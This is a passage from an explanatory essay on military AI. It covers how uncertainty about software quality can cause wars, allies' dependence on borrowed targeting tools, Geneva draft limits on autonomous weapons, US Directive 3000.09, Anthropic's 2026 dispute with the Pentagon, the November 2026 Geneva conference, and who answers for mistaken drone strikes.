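Fear of such a strike could be dangerous long before anyone could carry one out. Pimpale expects worried states to build more weapons and rely more on launching at the first warning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also warns that such states would have to take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Lowther and McGiffin proposed their American "dead hand" because they thought new weapons left too little time to respond to a first strike.

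### What if nobody knows whose software is better?

Payne thought that uncertainty about whose AI is best might be a more likely danger than one state's dominance. Satellite images can show how many ships and tanks a state has, but not how well its targeting program works. An update can improve the program overnight, and a government that proved the program's quality in public would help the enemy find its weaknesses.

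Suppose control of the strait is worth 100 to each side, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If both governments think they have an even chance of winning, each values a war at 40 (half of 100, minus 10). They can agree on any division of the strait's benefits that gives each side at least 40. But suppose each thinks its own software is better and puts its chance of winning at 65 per cent. At least one of them must be wrong, but each now values a war at 55. No division of 100 can give both sides 55, so both prefer to fight.

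Governments overestimated their chances in war long before AI, and nobody has shown that AI caused this mistake in a recent war. But a military staff could easily make it if they had seen only their own impressive test results, like those from the American planning trials, and had never tested the software against the enemy they faced.

### Allies that depend on someone else's software

Payne expected some countries without advanced AI to become client states under a "Pax AI". They might stay out of operations that still put their own soldiers at risk, and contribute little except political approval.

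Early forms of dependence already exist. The Washington Institute reports that US Central Command used a tool like Maven to help Saudi Arabia develop targets in Yemen, and that it has announced a joint military AI task force with the United Arab Emirates. The United States also depends on the companies behind Maven. It is harder to observe how much these arrangements limit a government's freedom.

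Suppose the president in the strait borrows targeting software from a friendly great power, and it helps her forces find 40 launchers a day instead of 10. If that power dislikes her war aims, it can switch the software off and cut the number her forces find by three quarters. It could also influence her campaign without any threat, because its engineers might have set the drones to fire at 80 per cent confidence when her staff would want 95. A company could even change her campaign by accident, with an update that raises the software's confidence scores for lorries.

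She could run a downloadable model on her own computers, where nobody abroad could switch it off, but she would still need the great power's satellites and intelligence. The great power also takes a risk by lending its software. If the software proposes the targets, the neighbour may treat the great power as a party to the war and ask its own larger ally for help, which the president's limits were meant to prevent.

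## Which rules keep decisions in human hands, and who answers for errors?

The president in the strait could demand a version of the borrowed software that fires only above 95 per cent confidence. Once a drone loses its link to its pilot, only the limits people set beforehand still apply. Diplomats, defence ministries and software companies have all tried to write such limits, and they disagree about who has the right to set them.

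### Limits set before the attack

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) gives a fairly complete list of rules for keeping decisions in human hands. It is a draft by a group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The December 2025 draft would have states limit which types of target a weapon can attack by itself, over what area, for how long and how many times. People would have to be able to switch the weapon off in time, or it would have to shut down or destroy itself. The weapon would not be allowed to significantly change its own mission settings in flight.

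| Rule | Level of war it reaches | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Only certain types of target | Tactical | Whether the software recognises the type correctly |
| A fixed area and duration | Tactical, partly operational | How many areas a general opens, and how often |
| A maximum number of attacks | Tactical | Which objects the weapon attacks |
| A duty to supervise | Tactical | Whether the supervisor has time to step in, and the plan for the campaign |
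| A power to stop | All three, if the order gets through | Damage already done, and the enemy's response |

Suppose the general lets drones attack launchers by themselves on one stretch of coast road for six hours a night. Five civilian lorries an hour use the road, and the software mistakes 2 per cent of them for launchers. The drones then meet 30 lorries a night and attack an average of 0.6 lorries a night by mistake. If the general shortens the period to two hours, they meet only ten lorries and the average falls to 0.2.

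If heavy rain raises the error rate to 20 per cent, the six-hour zone produces six mistaken attacks a night on average. A limit of two attacks would allow at most two mistakes, even if nobody noticed the software failing. But the enemy can exploit this limit by sending two decoys down the road ahead of the real launchers.

These limits do much less to control the size of a campaign. If the general opens 50 zones for 20 nights and allows two attacks per zone each night, the drones can make 2,000 attacks without breaking a rule. The draft asks states to restrict "the scale of the operation", but each state would decide what counts as one operation.

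Limits on area can express some of the president's political limits. She ruled out strikes on towns, which her staff can mark on a map. They can't do the same for her ban on anything that would draw in the neighbour's larger ally, because a map doesn't show which actions would do that.

Limits on target types are weaker because the software has to apply them. A drone can measure its position, at least while its navigation works, but it can only estimate whether a truck is a launcher. The UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) want a treaty to ban weapons whose effects the operator can't predict and weapons that target people, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). A ban on targeting people would be easier to apply than a rule to attack only enemy soldiers, since the software would not have to tell soldiers from civilians,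 but it would not protect the driver of a truck that looked like a launcher.

The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves open whether someone must watch each attack. Even a supervisor who is watching can't intervene if the link fails or too many drones attack at once.

The power to stop is the only one of these rules that the president can use directly. The draft would accept a timer in place of a radio link. Suppose drones with no link take off at 01:50 and shut down 40 minutes later. If the president agrees to a ceasefire that starts at 02:00, they can go on attacking until 02:30. Any state that wants to stop fighting when it promised to therefore has to keep its timers short or delay the ceasefire until they run out.

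### What American policy requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every shot, though people often read it that way. A commander who activates a well-tested weapon over an empty stretch of sea may already have exercised enough judgement.

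The 2023 text contains some of the limits in the Geneva draft. An autonomous weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised defences, such as a ship's guns against incoming missiles, are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

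All of this is internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not released one by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the directive's definitions over a complete rewrite. The definitions determine which weapons get the senior review. In Zaporizhzhia, people chose the petrol station and the Molniya drone chose the propane tanks. If an American drone worked the same way, an official who treated the station as the target could call the drone semi-autonomous and skip the review. The Geneva draft makes this harder because it can count a weapon as autonomous even if a person set the parameters of its target.

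Other American policy in 2026 has mostly aimed for speed. In January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy requiring the department's AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". In the autumn he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later, a Pentagon memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

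### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The phrase "any lawful use" led to a public fight with Anthropic, whose model Claude was already part of Maven. The company refused to permit two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models weren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without people, and that doing so would endanger soldiers and civilians. He didn't rule out such weapons permanently, and he offered to help make the technology more reliable.

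Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, but that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Unlike a company, an elected government answers to voters for how it fights. A commander also can't base a plan on software whose maker might object to an operation halfway through.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. The bombing of Iran began the next day, while Claude was still part of Maven. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case.

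The two sides were partly arguing about different things. A model's maker may know better than the customer how often it mistakes a lorry for a launcher, which is a technical question. But the Pentagon has a good case that the government should judge how many such mistakes are worth risking to reopen a strait. Still, "lawful" is a loose limit, because no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

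Anthropic's exclusion also covered only a small part of what Claude could do in a war. It would have stopped the model from attacking a target without human involvement, but it did not stop the model from helping to propose about a thousand targets in a day for people to approve.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

A treaty could define "lawful" more precisely. In November, the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate one. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

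The expert group had adopted its final report on 4 September, according to its chair in a United Nations transcript. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, according to IANS. They removed requirements that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" and that states take ethics into account. They also cut a rule requiring people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. The report still treats human control and judgement as necessary to comply with the law. In August, before these cuts, the ICRC had called the draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for treaty negotiations.

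At the start of the conference, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. By Friday afternoon, delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand. During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and then any commitment that the result would be binding. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions" and "restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all three words, and they were removed by half past three.

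The members agreed instead that the expert group should "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They put off deciding whether it will be binding until the group has finished drafting.

Jurist reports that Russia argued the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia's head of delegation also reportedly had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. They and many others argued that existing law was not written with automated targeting in mind.

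Russia is right that the law already applies, and the Geneva draft says so too. A commander must take precautions to spare civilians whatever the weapon. But the law doesn't specify how long a drone may search for a target by itself, or how many attacks it may make. One army could let its drones search for ten minutes and another for ten hours, and both could claim to obey the law.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had warned a week earlier that failure would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots criticised the new mandate for delaying a ban on weapons that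 target people.

Many states support rules on autonomous weapons, but fewer support a treaty than a non-binding resolution. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports on a vote in the UN General Assembly, whose resolution doesn't create binding rules. The headline of the group's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests firm support for a treaty, but Jurist describes these 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

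Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks its supporters will now have to pursue it outside the convention. Opponents of landmines did this in the 1990s, and most of the world's states joined the resulting treaty. Russia and the United States never joined, and in 2025 five states that border Russia decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could have the same problem, since the states most likely to use such weapons would have the strongest reasons to stay out.

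### Decision-support systems fall outside the talks

The Geneva draft covers weapons that "identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator. Maven falls outside that definition because it only proposes targets and doesn't attack them itself. The missiles that hit the school in Minab also fall outside it, because people approved the target. Even a treaty that included every limit in the draft would not have required anyone to check the old database entry.

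The deleted rule about reviewing AI-identified targets came closest to closing this gap, but even it would have needed a definition of a review, since a reviewer may have only seconds. The December draft included a request that states reduce automation bias as far as possible, but only among people who use autonomous weapons.

Governments discuss the wider uses of military AI elsewhere. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that they have paid more attention to these uses since 2023, at the UN and at a series of summits on responsible military AI. The United States supported a General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2024 but opposed a similar one a year later, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The later resolution authorised only a three-day meeting and a summary of it. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of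 AI* reports the American objection that the resolution could lead towards global governance of the technology.

China may not fill the gap. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an opinion piece from the Canadian think tank CIGI, accuses China and the United States of abandoning efforts to prevent the worst outcomes of AI in war.

Three days after the Geneva conference, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, used broader language at the UN Security Council. She said that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). "Technology or method" could include a program that ranks targets or drafts a campaign plan. No proposal with comparable support turns that principle into rules for a headquarters, such as a minimum time for reviewing each target or a maximum age for the intelligence behind it.

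There are even fewer rules at the strategic level. Apart from the pledges some states have made about nuclear weapons, leaders are free to take advice from any machine.

### Is anyone to blame when a machine gets it wrong?

Suppose one of the drones over the coast road has a learned policy. It attacks a bus that is taking fishermen home with their masts tied to the roof, and kills eleven people. The philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote in 2004 that learning machines can create a "responsibility gap", and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons three years later. For the bus, the argument goes like this:

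1. People deserve blame for a death only if they intended it, or could have foreseen it and failed to take reasonable care.
2. Nobody intended the drone to attack the bus.
3. Nobody could have foreseen the attack, because the drone's behaviour came from training and not from rules that someone wrote.
4. The drone can't deserve blame, because it can't understand that it did wrong.
5. So nobody deserves blame for the eleven deaths.

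The third premise is the weakest. Nobody could have foreseen the attack on this particular bus, but a general who knows the software's record can foresee that such attacks will happen. If 3 per cent of the drones' attacks are mistakes and the general allows 200, the chance of no mistake at all is

0.97^200 ≈ 0.002

or about 0.2 per cent. The general was almost certain to cause a mistaken attack, and only didn't know when or where. Whether the general deserves blame then depends on reasonable care, such as closing the zone during the hours when buses run.

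Other people may have been careless too. An engineer might have known that the software confused masts with missiles and told nobody, and the officer who tested the drone might never have tried it on a bus. One person's blame doesn't reduce another's, so the engineer's silence doesn't excuse the officer's poor test.

A gap in responsibility remains if everyone took proper care and the drone failed in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. This can also happen with ordinary weapons, as when a well-made bomb loses a fin and falls on a house. Learned policies could make such cases more common, because people can't test them in every situation that may arise.

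Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a war can be just only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it. But suppose human pilots would kill 20 civilians by mistake in a campaign, ten through carelessness, while drones would kill eight, one through someone's carelessness. Sparrow's principle seems to favour the pilots, even though they would kill twelve more civilians. Many of the civilians at risk would presumably prefer the drones.

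Armies can also blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. One example is the officer an Army board wanted to reprimand after a Patriot shot down the F-18. A reviewer who approves a target every few minutes is in a similar position, because her signature makes her easy to blame.

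### Who has to answer?

Under military law's long-standing doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine doesn't fit the bus case very well because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, which a drone can't do.

The general still answers directly for the decision to open the zone. If the general knew that buses used the road and that the drones couldn't tell them from launchers, a court could treat the decision itself as an unlawful attack. Proving a war crime is harder, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. A careless general might therefore deserve blame and lose command without being guilty of a war crime.

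Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for what its armed forces do. If the attack broke international law, the president's government owes the families compensation even if no court convicts anyone. This closes much of the gap for the families, but an honest mistake made after proper precautions may not break the law.

Governments can still pay in such cases. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died when the Vincennes shot down their airliner, without admitting legal liability. A state could promise in advance to compensate the victims of its autonomous weapons whether or not anyone was at fault. This would also give the state a financial reason to test the weapons properly.

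Under the Geneva draft, responsibility would stay with states and people because it cannot be transferred to a machine. The draft would also have states investigate possible violations of the law. An investigation needs records of what the drone's camera captured, how the software scored it, which version was running and who set the threshold. Provisions on traceability and explainability were meant to secure such records, but IANS reports that the September text dropped them.

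Tracing a decision in this way is different from answering for it. Ukrainian investigators traced much of the Molniya's decision from its wreckage, but that did not make anyone in Russia explain the attack. The president could also accept responsibility for the bus incident on the day it happened, before anyone knew why the drone fired. In the Minab case, journalists have traced the probable cause, but the American government has kept its findings secret.
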